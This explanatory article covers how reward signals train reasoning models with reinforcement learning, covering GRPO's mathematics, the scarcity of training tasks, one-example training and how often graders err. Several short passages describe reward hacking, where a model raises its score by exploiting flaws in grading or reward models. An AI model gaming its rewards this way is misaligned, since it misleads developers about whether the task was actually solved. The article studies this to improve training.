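# High-quality reward signals as a bottleneck in training reasoning models

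## How rewards train a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before answering. Developers train one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers give it problems, let it attempt each one several times, score the attempts, and adjust its weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning (RL), and the score is the reward signal.

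Many researchers and companies now hold that the supply of good reward signals limits how far this training can go. For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build training tasks, and concluded that making such tasks has become "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". They argue that extra computing power is largely wasted on poor or repetitive tasks. Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI*, a conference talk, places the bottleneck in work where nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. Scale AI sells training data and several of the interviewees sell tasks, which is a reason to give their claims somewhat less weight. But DeepSeek-AI (2025), a model developer, came to a similar view in *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes the key to reasoning ability as hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing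 power. The first two are reward data, and the third is the obvious alternative candidate for the bottleneck.

### The parts of a task

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a very simple example, in which the prompt is to add up all the prime numbers less than 20. The model works through the addition and puts its final answer in a box, a typesetting convention that lets a short pattern-matching rule extract the number. A small program, the grader, compares that number with the answer key, 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One complete attempt by the model is called a rollout, and the prompt and grader together make up the task.

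A software task has the same parts as the arithmetic problem, but more of them are visible. Barber and Denain describe a code repository frozen at one point in its history, with a bug and a set of tests that fail because of it. The prompt tells the model to fix the bug. The model can open files, edit them and run programs, and these actions, along with the files and operating system they affect, form the environment. The arithmetic problem has almost no environment, because the model can only write. In the software task, a rollout is a sequence of actions, and the answer key is the test suite, which the grader runs once the model has finished. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of this type, the grader checks that tests that used to fail now pass and that tests that used to pass still do.

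Some people use "environment" to mean the whole bundle. The number of tasks per environment also differs by field. A simulated spreadsheet program might host hundreds, while a repository often hosts just one.

Many different programs can fix the same bug, whereas the sum of those primes has only one correct value. Lambert recalls that he and his co-authors first planned to call the method RL with "ground truth" rewards, then settled on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a checking function can confirm a correct answer that nobody wrote down in advance.

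In *There is no posttraining data commons*, Hall (2026) points out that the text for pretraining already existed, thanks to decades of encyclopedias, forums and open-source code. Post-training needs tasks, which are scarce because people seldom leave them behind in a form that a machine can attempt, undo and attempt again from exactly the same starting point. Software engineers come closest, since they routinely save old versions, write tests and package the environment a program needs, but even their work yields few usable tasks. SWE-bench began with a bit over 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 repositories. Only 11,407 had been accepted, were linked to a description of the problem and came with a changed test. About 80% of those then failed to run, often because nobody could reconstruct the software as it had been, leaving 2,294 tasks, or roughly one for every forty changes collected.

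### From scores to weights

Training repeats one cycle thousands of times. The current model attempts a task several times, choosing its words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The grader scores each attempt, called a rollout. An algorithm converts the scores into a positive or negative number for each rollout, then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (words or fragments of words) in rollouts with positive numbers more probable and those in rollouts with negative numbers less probable. The next cycle starts from the adjusted model.

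A widely used way of converting the scores is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the model makes *G* attempts at a task and earns rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. Write *μ* for the mean of these rewards and *σ* for their standard deviation. The number attached to attempt *i*, called its advantage, is then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An attempt's advantage compares its reward only with those of the model's other attempts at the same task. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the other six fail and earn 0. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, and because there are three times as many failures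 as successes, each success's advantage is three times as large in magnitude as each failure's.

If a share *p* of the rollouts succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*) and each failure gets −√(*p*/(1−*p*)). With one success in eight rollouts, the success gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With seven successes, each success gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task in that round.

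The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), instead compares each attempt with a prediction. A second network, typically about as large as the model itself, predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, which takes extra memory and computing power. DeepSeek-AI adds that this prediction is especially hard to make for long reasoning, because the model may later revise what it wrote at the start. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with the group's average.

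Two mechanisms keep updates from changing the model too much. Clipping limits how much the model can gain in a single update by changing the probability of an attempt. A penalty discourages the model from drifting from a reference copy, and a coefficient sets the penalty's strength. DeepSeekMath scored attempts with a learned model and used a coefficient of 0.04. For R1-Zero, the first of the two models in the R1 paper, DeepSeek-AI scored attempts with fixed rules and used 0.001. The smaller coefficient is consistent with greater trust in the score, but the two runs differed in many other ways.

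This scheme uses a crude reward that *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) calls an outcome-level reward, meaning the model receives a single score at the end of an attempt and nothing for the steps before it. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so if the model makes two mistakes and recovers, the tokens in the mistakes get +1.73 as well as those in the recovery. Over many attempts this should mostly average out, because mistakes are more common in failures. Step-level rewards, which score each stage of the reasoning, give denser feedback, and DeepSeekMath tried them. But they require a way to judge intermediate steps, usually another trained model. DeepSeek-AI refused to use such models on reasoning tasks in R1 because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting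 a flaw in the grading rather than by doing the task.

Even crude scores can improve a model's reasoning considerably if there are enough of them. At each step of R1-Zero's training, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, for a total of 512 attempts. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million scored attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, even though DeepSeek-AI showed it no worked examples of reasoning.

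### Preference ratings and checkable answers

Developers already used reinforcement learning to train earlier language models, in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the rollouts. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. A good explanation is clear, accurate, complete and helpful, and there is no number to look up that would settle whether a response has all these qualities.

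RLVR has an advantage over RLHF because its answer key stays correct as training changes the model. If the answer to a problem is 77, it is still 77 after ten thousand updates. Neither method needs people to rate every response. Paying people to read 5.3 million long solutions would be infeasible, but an RLHF reward model, once trained, can score any number of rollouts. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, and it does so best for responses like those it was trained on. Pan and colleagues note that as training changes the model, the reward model has to extrapolate to text less and less like its training data. Eventually the model being trained finds responses that score well without being good.

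DeepSeek-R1 shows the difference between rule-based rewards and reward models in practice. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards on maths, code and logic for all 10,400 steps. For the finished R1, it also wanted helpful and harmless answers to ordinary requests, and trained reward models for those. The preferences for helpfulness came from another language model's comparisons of 66,000 pairs of answers, a common substitute for human raters. In the final stage of RL, DeepSeek-AI used these preference scores for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, having found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for post-training open models, provides smaller evidence in the same direction. In an experiment on grade-school maths problems, checked answers alone worked better than checked answers plus a reward model's scores.

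Checkable answers made it possible to train on the same problems many more times. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on written examples makes one or two. But requiring checkable answers also narrowed the range of tasks. DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of its training set because their correctness was difficult to determine, and kept problems that end in a number, an expression or an equation. The range has since widened. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts proofs in the formal language Lean, which a computer can check line by line, as data that a program can verify. It separates these from tasks where the grader inspects the state of an environment after the model has acted, and from tasks, in medicine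 or safety for instance, where someone or something has to judge the result.

A checkable answer can also be graded incorrectly. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers* that GRPO strengthens whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### From maths problems to work with tools

The basic idea was in use before it became well known. Lambert traces it through several projects of 2022 and 2023 that trained models on their own correct solutions, and through work that used the results of running code as feedback. These efforts were either smaller in scale than what followed or improved maths while weakening other abilities.

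OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement, reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME with one attempt each, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. It also reported that performance kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for reinforcement learning, and that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining". The announcement did not describe the rewards, but Barber and Denain write that o1 was trained on maths and coding problems with verifiable answers.

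Tülu 3 introduced the name two months later. It used PPO to train on only about 30,000 prompts, half maths problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. The reward was 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Scores rose on the skills it trained, but the average across all tests did not necessarily rise. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI published R1 with its weights and a detailed account of the method, and much of the industry followed. Lambert lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025 alone.

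R1's training set, which illustrates the state of the field at the time, contained 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real repositories. DeepSeek-AI acknowledged that it had done little large-scale RL on software engineering because running the tests took too long, and that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. It expected to add tool use soon, since an environment for it is "not hard to build".

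Developers did move into this area quickly, but that view was optimistic about how well they would do it. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, which trained a model on real software repositories by comparing its code changes with the ones programmers had made. The model solved 41.0% of a human-checked version of SWE-bench. From mid-2025, the reports in Lambert's list increasingly describe training for agents, models that carry out many steps with tools. Barber and Denain found the strongest growth in office work, such as updating customer records or building a spreadsheet table, often inside a copy of the commercial software. One lab researcher told them that many of these copies are buggy and useless.

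By October 2026 the experiments had become much larger. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) at Apple generated 458,752 tool-use tasks and trained 849 models on different selections from them. As the data budget grew, increasing the variety of tools and databases helped more than increasing the number of tasks. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much training material a developer has.

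### What a reward has to be

*Envs-FORGE* (2026), a method for generating agent tasks, is based on the premise that training needs tests that give reliable rewards and tasks whose difficulty suits the current model. Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for much the same, with resistance to reward hacking as their top priority. In terms of the training loop, these demands amount to three properties.

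A reward must be informative, meaning that some rollouts score better than others; otherwise every advantage is zero. Whether scores differ depends on the model as much as on the task, and it changes as the model improves. To select tasks with informative rewards, *ProgAgent* (2026) ran a strong model eight times on each candidate and kept only tasks that the model solved sometimes, but less than 80% of the time. It then trained smaller models on those tasks, so the filter measured difficulty for a different model from the ones being trained.

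A reward must also be correct, meaning that right attempts score well and wrong ones don't. It must also be hard to exploit. As one interviewee put it, "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". This is stricter than being correct on ordinary attempts. A grader that wrongly accepts one attempt in a hundred may look excellent, but if the model can learn to produce that kind of attempt reliably, training will push it to do so.

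## Why a fixed set of tasks stops teaching

A set of tasks chosen at the right difficulty gradually becomes less useful as a model trains on it. The model learns to solve some tasks every time and keeps failing others every time. In both cases, all its attempts at a task receive the same grade.

### When every attempt gets the same grade

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's update for a single task has a simple form, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out. Suppose that *k* of *G* rollouts succeed. Write *s*₊ for the average change to the weights that would make the successful rollouts more probable, and *s*₋ for the same average over the failures. Weighting these changes by GRPO's advantages and averaging over the group gives an update that depends on *σ*, the standard deviation of the rewards:

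$$\text{update} = \sigma\,(s_+ - s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The update pushes the model toward its successes and away from its failures, with a strength proportional to *σ*. With eight rollouts, *σ* is 0.5 if four succeed and 0.33 if only one does. If none or all succeed, *σ* is zero and the task contributes no gradient except from the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, which doesn't depend on the grades.

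How often this happens depends on the pass rate *p*. If the rollouts are independent, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The group is mixed in every other case, so

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

If a model passes a hard task 2% of the time, the chance that all 16 rollouts in a group fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The chance that all succeed is negligible, so about 28% of groups are mixed, meaning they contain both successes and failures. With 64 rollouts per group, about 73% are mixed. At a pass rate of 95%, about 56% of groups of 16 are mixed.

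| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts | 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% | 40% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 99% |

Tasks are useful across a wide range of pass rates, so a developer doesn't need to aim for exactly 50%. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) calculates that with only eight rollouts, at least half of groups are mixed for any pass rate between about 8% and 92%. Mixed groups become rare as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that for very low pass rates, the chance of a mixed group is roughly the number of rollouts times the pass rate, so raising a pass rate from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the number of useful groups.

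Developers can also easily mistake a hard task for an impossible one. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that at a pass rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts contribute nothing to training. In nearly all of those groups, every rollout failed. A developer who dropped each task after one such group would discard many tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

Unanimous groups waste computing power, because the model has to write out every attempt before anyone knows that the grades agree. A common technique, dynamic sampling, discards these groups and draws more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps the updates informative, but doesn't recover the computing power used to generate the discarded attempts.

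*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two versions of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. That fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that all-fail groups hurt performance, since a worse model fails more problems anyway.

Part of the problem comes from the algorithm. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) traces the zero gradient to GRPO subtracting the group's mean reward, and proposes giving every success +1 and every failure −1 regardless of the group's other results. Training on a group of failures then makes those attempts less probable, which on average raises the chance of a success next time. But the average update is proportional to how quickly the pass rate changes with the weights, and this is usually tiny for a task the model almost never solves. The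 model can learn what to avoid from eight failures, but it gets no example of a successful attempt.

### How much information a grade carries

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that even a group of attempts with both passes and failures provides little information per attempt. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or a million.

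In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns at every token which token actually came next. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but some tokens are far more common than others and the preceding text narrows the choice, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. The grade on a 10,000-token reasoning attempt supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. If an agent writes a million tokens before it is graded, the grade supplies at most a millionth of a bit per token.

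One bit is also the best case. The information in a grade depends on how surprising it is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information only when the pass rate is 50%. At 95% it gives about 0.29 bits, and at 2% about 0.14. So as training drives the pass rates in a fixed set toward 0% or 100%, each attempt yields less information for the same amount of compute.

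Ord cautions that these figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He also notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are far more useful than others. Whether a proof worked is nearly always relevant to doing proofs, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is relevant to very little.

In practice, some bits seem to be much more useful than others. R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.66 megabytes. By Ord's estimate, less than 2 million tokens of ordinary text carry as much information. Yet those bits were enough to raise the model's AIME accuracy about fivefold. Either they were exceptionally valuable, or the model already had much of the ability and needed only a little information to bring it out. Ord guesses that RL adds depth in the areas it trains on but gives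 up the breadth that pretraining provides.

### Adding new tasks to a stalled model

If the argument so far is right, most of a heavily trained model's old tasks should be useless to it, and new tasks should help it more than further training on the old ones. Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested both predictions in *Golden Goose*. They started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-weight model already trained with RL for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks in maths, coding, science, logic and instruction following. They ran the model 16 times on each task and counted the task as effective if some runs succeeded and others failed. Only about 25% of the tasks, roughly 34,000, were still effective.

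To get more tasks, the team turned to text that contains good reasoning but no answer a program can check. They used solutions from an olympiad maths forum, including whole proofs, as well as coding problems that lacked tests and questions and answers from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. For each item, they asked GPT-5, the strongest model available to them at the time, to cut out several consecutive important steps and write wrong alternatives similar in style and length to the missing passage. The model in training is given the text with the gap and must pick the right passage from nine options in random order. The grader only has to compare the choice with the answer key.

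One example asks why a dark blue solution forms when ammonia is added to copper sulphate. The worked answer leaves out the step in which ammonia reacts with water to release hydroxide ions, and the wrong options are equations that look similar to the missing one. A program to grade a free-form explanation of this chemistry would be hard to write, but a program can check the letter of the chosen option.

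The team first considered having the model write the missing passage itself, with another model as judge. The model scored zero on every attempt at more than 83% of the maths tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. When the model instead chose from three options, most tasks were too easy because it could eliminate the wrong ones by spotting flaws. With nine options, over 70% of tasks gave a mixture of successes and failures.

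The resulting set had just over 0.7 million tasks, about 70% of them effective for the 1.5B model. It added more than 450,000 effective tasks, about 13 times as many as remained in the old set. However, a model can easily produce a mixed group on a multiple-choice question by guessing. With nine options, a random guess would be right one time in nine, and 16 guesses would produce a mixed group about 85% of the time. The 70% figure therefore shows that the tasks can supply a gradient, but not that the model learns anything useful from it.

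The evidence for that comes from the training runs. The team continued training the 1.5B model for another 1,100 GPU-hours, either on the old tasks alone or with the new ones added. These are the changes in score, in percentage points:

| Subject | Old tasks only | New tasks added |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| Coding | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |

Most of the test questions were not multiple-choice, so the model had learned more than how to pick among options.

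Lu and colleagues found that a stronger model stopped improving sooner. The same recipe had improved a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, stalled after about 300. Another 156 steps on the old tasks lowered its maths average from 71.65 to 70.36 and its science score by 1.52 points, while its coding score rose by 0.43. With the new tasks added, 270 further steps raised all three scores by between 2.18 and 2.40 points. The two runs differ in length, so this comparison is less clean than the one on the 1.5B model, but the falling maths and science scores suggest that the run on the old tasks didn't just need more time.

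This intervention is good evidence that the supply of tasks was holding both models back, since extra computing power helped little on its own and considerably more when combined with new tasks. It is less clear whether the new tasks helped because they were fresh or because they covered subjects that the old set had neglected. The 1.5B model gained most in science, which the old set covered least. RLVE, a collection of environments that adjust their own difficulty, improved the same model greatly in maths but by only 0.62 points in science.

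The team also tried the method on cybersecurity, where it found no open RL tasks, and made 180,000 tasks from web pages. After 100 steps, the 4B model's average score on three cybersecurity tests rose from 74.55 to 78.99. Most of the gain came from one multiple-choice test, where the score rose by more than ten points. Scores on the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

### More attempts at the old tasks

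The table of mixed groups suggests that attempting each old task many more times could also help. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), an overlapping NVIDIA team, had already raised the number of rollouts per task from 16 to 512 on the same 1.5B model. The share of generated samples that survived dynamic sampling rose from 41% to 62%, and the model began to improve again. Its maths score rose from 61.69 to 63.03 and its coding score from 52.00 to 54.20. With 16 rollouts, its maths score had peaked at 62.08 and then slipped slightly.

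Liu and colleagues conclude that such plateaus come from too little exploration rather than a fundamental limit. They are right that whether a task is used up depends on the number of attempts. A task with a pass rate of 0.5% gives a mixed group 8% of the time with 16 rollouts and 92% of the time with 512. So some of the 75% of tasks that Lu and colleagues counted as ineffective would have become useful again with more attempts.

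But the method uses a lot of computing power. The longest run took 174 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. That is ten times what the Golden Goose run used on the same model, for half the gain in maths and a similar gain in coding. The two experiments were separate, so their scores may not be strictly comparable, but the difference in computing power is large. Scores on some benchmarks also failed to improve consistently with either number of rollouts. The team suggests that even 512 may have been too few for the harder problems. More computing power can therefore substitute for new tasks up to a point, but inefficiently.

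### Training on a single example

Training on one task can sometimes improve a model as much as training on a thousand, which complicates the claim that tasks are scarce. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, on a single problem. They copied it 128 times to fill each batch and took eight rollouts per copy. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached when trained on 1,209 problems that included this one.

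The problems that worked best were ordinary. One was to find the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail. Before any training, the model could already solve most of it and made errors mainly on the last step, the cube root of 2048. The answer key gave 12.8, which is slightly off, since the correct value is about 12.7. Many other problems gave gains of around 30 points when used alone.

The model kept improving on the test even after it had learned to solve its one training problem. Training accuracy approached 100% within 100 steps, but when the model was trained on one of the examples, its average score on six maths benchmarks rose another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By the end, the model was writing multilingual gibberish around its correct solution to the training problem, but its answers to test questions were still readable.

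This can be consistent with the mixed-group argument. Even if the model solved its problem 99% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight would still be mixed, or about ten of the 128 groups in each batch. The training also included an entropy term, an incentive for varied output, which kept the model trying new ways to reach the answer. Without that term, Wang and colleagues saw little improvement after step 150.

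Their own control experiments suggest that most of the gain was the release of an ability the model already had:

- With the entropy term alone and no reward of any kind, the MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points.
- With a reward for giving a final answer in the expected format, right or wrong, it rose by about 29 points.
- With a correct-answer reward on the sail problem, it rose by about 37 points.

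The formatting effect involved more than boxing the answer. The untrained model still scored about 36% when another model checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, so it had often failed to reach the answer at all. Brief training seems to have taught it to complete its solutions. For a larger model with 7 billion weights, placing the solved sail problem in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% it reached through training on that problem.

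The advantage of the full set was larger in a model that already reasoned at length. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, later the base for ProRL-1.5B-v2, training on one example raised the average score across six benchmarks by 6.9 points, while training on all 1,209 problems raised it by 11.7. Performance with one example also began to fall after about 100 training steps.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method*, tested when one example is enough. They measured how often a model found at least one correct answer in several tries before any RL, then trained it on either one example or a full set. One example helped substantially where the model was already capable. On MATH500, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 40.8% to between 58.7% and 65.2%, depending on the example, compared with 71.0% for the full set. On SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, the same model started at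 1.5%. One example left it between 0.8% and 2.4%, while the full set raised it to 42.6%.

Memorised test questions could explain some of the maths results, because Qwen2.5-7B could complete many MATH500 problems word for word from their openings. But Wu and colleagues found the same effect on unfamiliar arithmetic operations that showed no sign of memorisation. Training on one example raised the score on these from 27.2% to between 60.4% and 69.2%. They conclude that one-example training draws out capabilities the model already has. When they trained the model on a logic puzzle it could already solve at least occasionally, it soon mastered the puzzle and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types.

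The January 2026 paper *One Sample to Rule Them All* extends the one-example result, reporting that training on a single well-chosen maths problem can improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better still. This is useful for drawing out broad skills with few examples, but it doesn't show that one problem could produce SynLogic's jump from 1.5% to 42.6%. That jump took many tasks, and it is the best evidence here that a model learned new skills rather than drawing on ones it already had.

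### Repeating tasks

Developers choose between repeating a smaller set of tasks often and repeating a larger set less. Tan, Geng and colleagues tested this choice in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (ACL 2026). They held the total number of training problems fixed, counting repeats, and varied how many were distinct. Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final score. At 100 repetitions the model clearly overfitted, meaning that it did worse on new problems.

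At 512 problems per step, about 100 steps used roughly 51,000 problems in total. So about 2,000 distinct maths problems worked as well as 51,000, while about 500 did not. This is encouraging for anyone with a small collection, but 100 steps is a short run, and the 4B model in the Golden Goose experiment also improved for its first 300 steps.

Whether a task is still worth repeating probably depends on the model's pass rate on it, not on how often it has been repeated. By the batch sizes that Liu and colleagues list, the 1.5B model went through its 136,000 tasks at least 11 times on average over 3,000 steps. That may be fewer than 25 repetitions, but the model's pass rate on the tasks had changed, and only a quarter of them remained effective by Lu and colleagues' count. A task can be repeated many times while the model still sometimes fails it, but even one repetition is wasted if the model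 already solves it every time.

Tan and colleagues also found that training on maths alone improved results on other maths tests but brought only marginal gains in coding and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. This fits Ord's guess about breadth and means that repeating maths problems is a poor substitute for tasks in other subjects.

Returns to extra data diminished too. On the fitted curve for the untuned Qwen2.5 models, doubling the number of problems cuts the failure rate by only about 3.5% in relative terms for the 7B model, and by about 8% for the 72B model. A larger model learns more from each problem, so it might also exhaust a given set sooner. The 4B model stalled earlier than the 1.5B model, which is consistent with this, but the two had different starting points, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

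Nearly all of this public evidence comes from small models. The experiments on stalled training used models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, the one-example studies went up to 8 billion, and Tan and colleagues ran their repetition test only at 7 billion, although the rest of their study reached 72 billion. The formula for mixed groups holds at any size, but these experiments can't show how quickly the largest models' pass rates approach 0 or 100%, or how much of those models' improvement comes from drawing out abilities they already had rather than learning new ones.

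## How often graders err, and what their errors cost

The calculations about mixed groups assume every grade is correct. Real graders produce false positives, where a wrong attempt earns a reward, and false negatives, where a correct attempt doesn't. Either error can come from the answer key or from the grader that applies it.

The sail problem's answer key is slightly off, so even a perfect grader would reject the correct answer. A faulty grader can also make mistakes when the key is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3.

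A wrong answer key affects every attempt at just one question, while a faulty grader can err on any question whose answer can take several forms. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) treats faulty graders as a problem that engineers can often fix, and wrong keys as a lasting bottleneck. A better grader helps on every question at once, but someone has to find and correct wrong keys one at a time.

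### How often graders are wrong

Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on answers to questions from four maths training sets. The standard was GPT-4o's judgments, which the researchers had confirmed closely matched human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. But the checkers rejected about 14% of right answers on average, and up to 22% on a harder set. A fixed rule can easily fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°.

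These rejections became more common with stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. They were also more common outside maths, and one of the checkers rejected 53% of correct answers to general science questions.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li et al., 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were right. This is a share of the rejections, not of the right answers, and it rises sharply as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same. Suppose a checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If the model gets 60 of 100 answers right, the checker rejects about 8 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 17% of its rejections are mistakes. If the model gets 90 right, the checker rejects about 13 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so 56% are mistakes.

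Xu and colleagues found that grading errors most often came from ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality. The checker's settings also affect how often it errs. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers graded the same rewritten answers. All the answers were mathematically identical to the key, but the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or larger.

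A language model used as a judge copes better with varied wording. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, compared judges with a rule checker on 2,000 answers that people had labelled. This is the percentage each grader judged correctly:

| Type of answer | Rule checker | GPT-4o | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 83.6 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| Expression | 72.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Multiple choice | 19.4 | 96.8 | 99.0 |
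| Free text | 8.6 | 90.8 | 92.6 |

Half of the answers were right, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. The rule checker scored far below that on multiple choice and free text, presumably because the test counts it as an error when the checker can't process an answer.

The judges did much worse on a second set of 1,000 answers, which Yan and colleagues chose because five strong judges had split three to two on them. The best judge got 72.6% right, but a grader that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%, because 709 of the answers were wrong. Yan and colleagues attribute this imbalance to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. The selection makes the set unusually hard, so 72.6% is a poor guide to everyday accuracy, but it does show that judges are weak on the difficult cases where they are most needed.

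Cai and colleagues measured both kinds of error on MATH-500, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. A rule checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. A language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. In another test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, leaned toward rejecting answers. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Developers therefore have to measure both rates for the grader they use.

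### How errors weaken the signal

If a grader's errors are random, a single number summarises their average effect on training. Write *a* for the false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that the grader accepts, and *b* for the false-negative rate, the share of right attempts that it rejects. A right attempt earns 1 with probability 1 − *b*, and a wrong attempt earns 1 with probability *a*. On average, then, a right attempt earns more than a wrong one by

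$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

A perfect grader has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has a *J* of 0, and a grader that is always wrong has a *J* of −1. For the two MATH-500 graders,

- the rule checker has *J* = 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896, or about 0.90
- the language model has *J* = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502, or about 0.50.

*J* scales the learning signal because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If the model's true pass rate is *p*, the mean grade in a large group is *q* = *a* + *Jp*. After the subtraction, the expected value is *J*(1 − *p*) for a right attempt and −*Jp* for a wrong one. These are *J* times the values a perfect grader would give, 1 − *p* and −*p*. Any leniency that applies equally to all attempts cancels out in the subtraction.

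GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the grades, which the errors also change. Compared with a perfect grader, the average update therefore has a relative size of

$$J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

If the MATH-500 error rates held on tasks of every difficulty, the average update would shrink to these percentages of its proper size:

| True pass rate | Rule checker | Language-model judge |
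|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94% | 23% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 55% | 28% |

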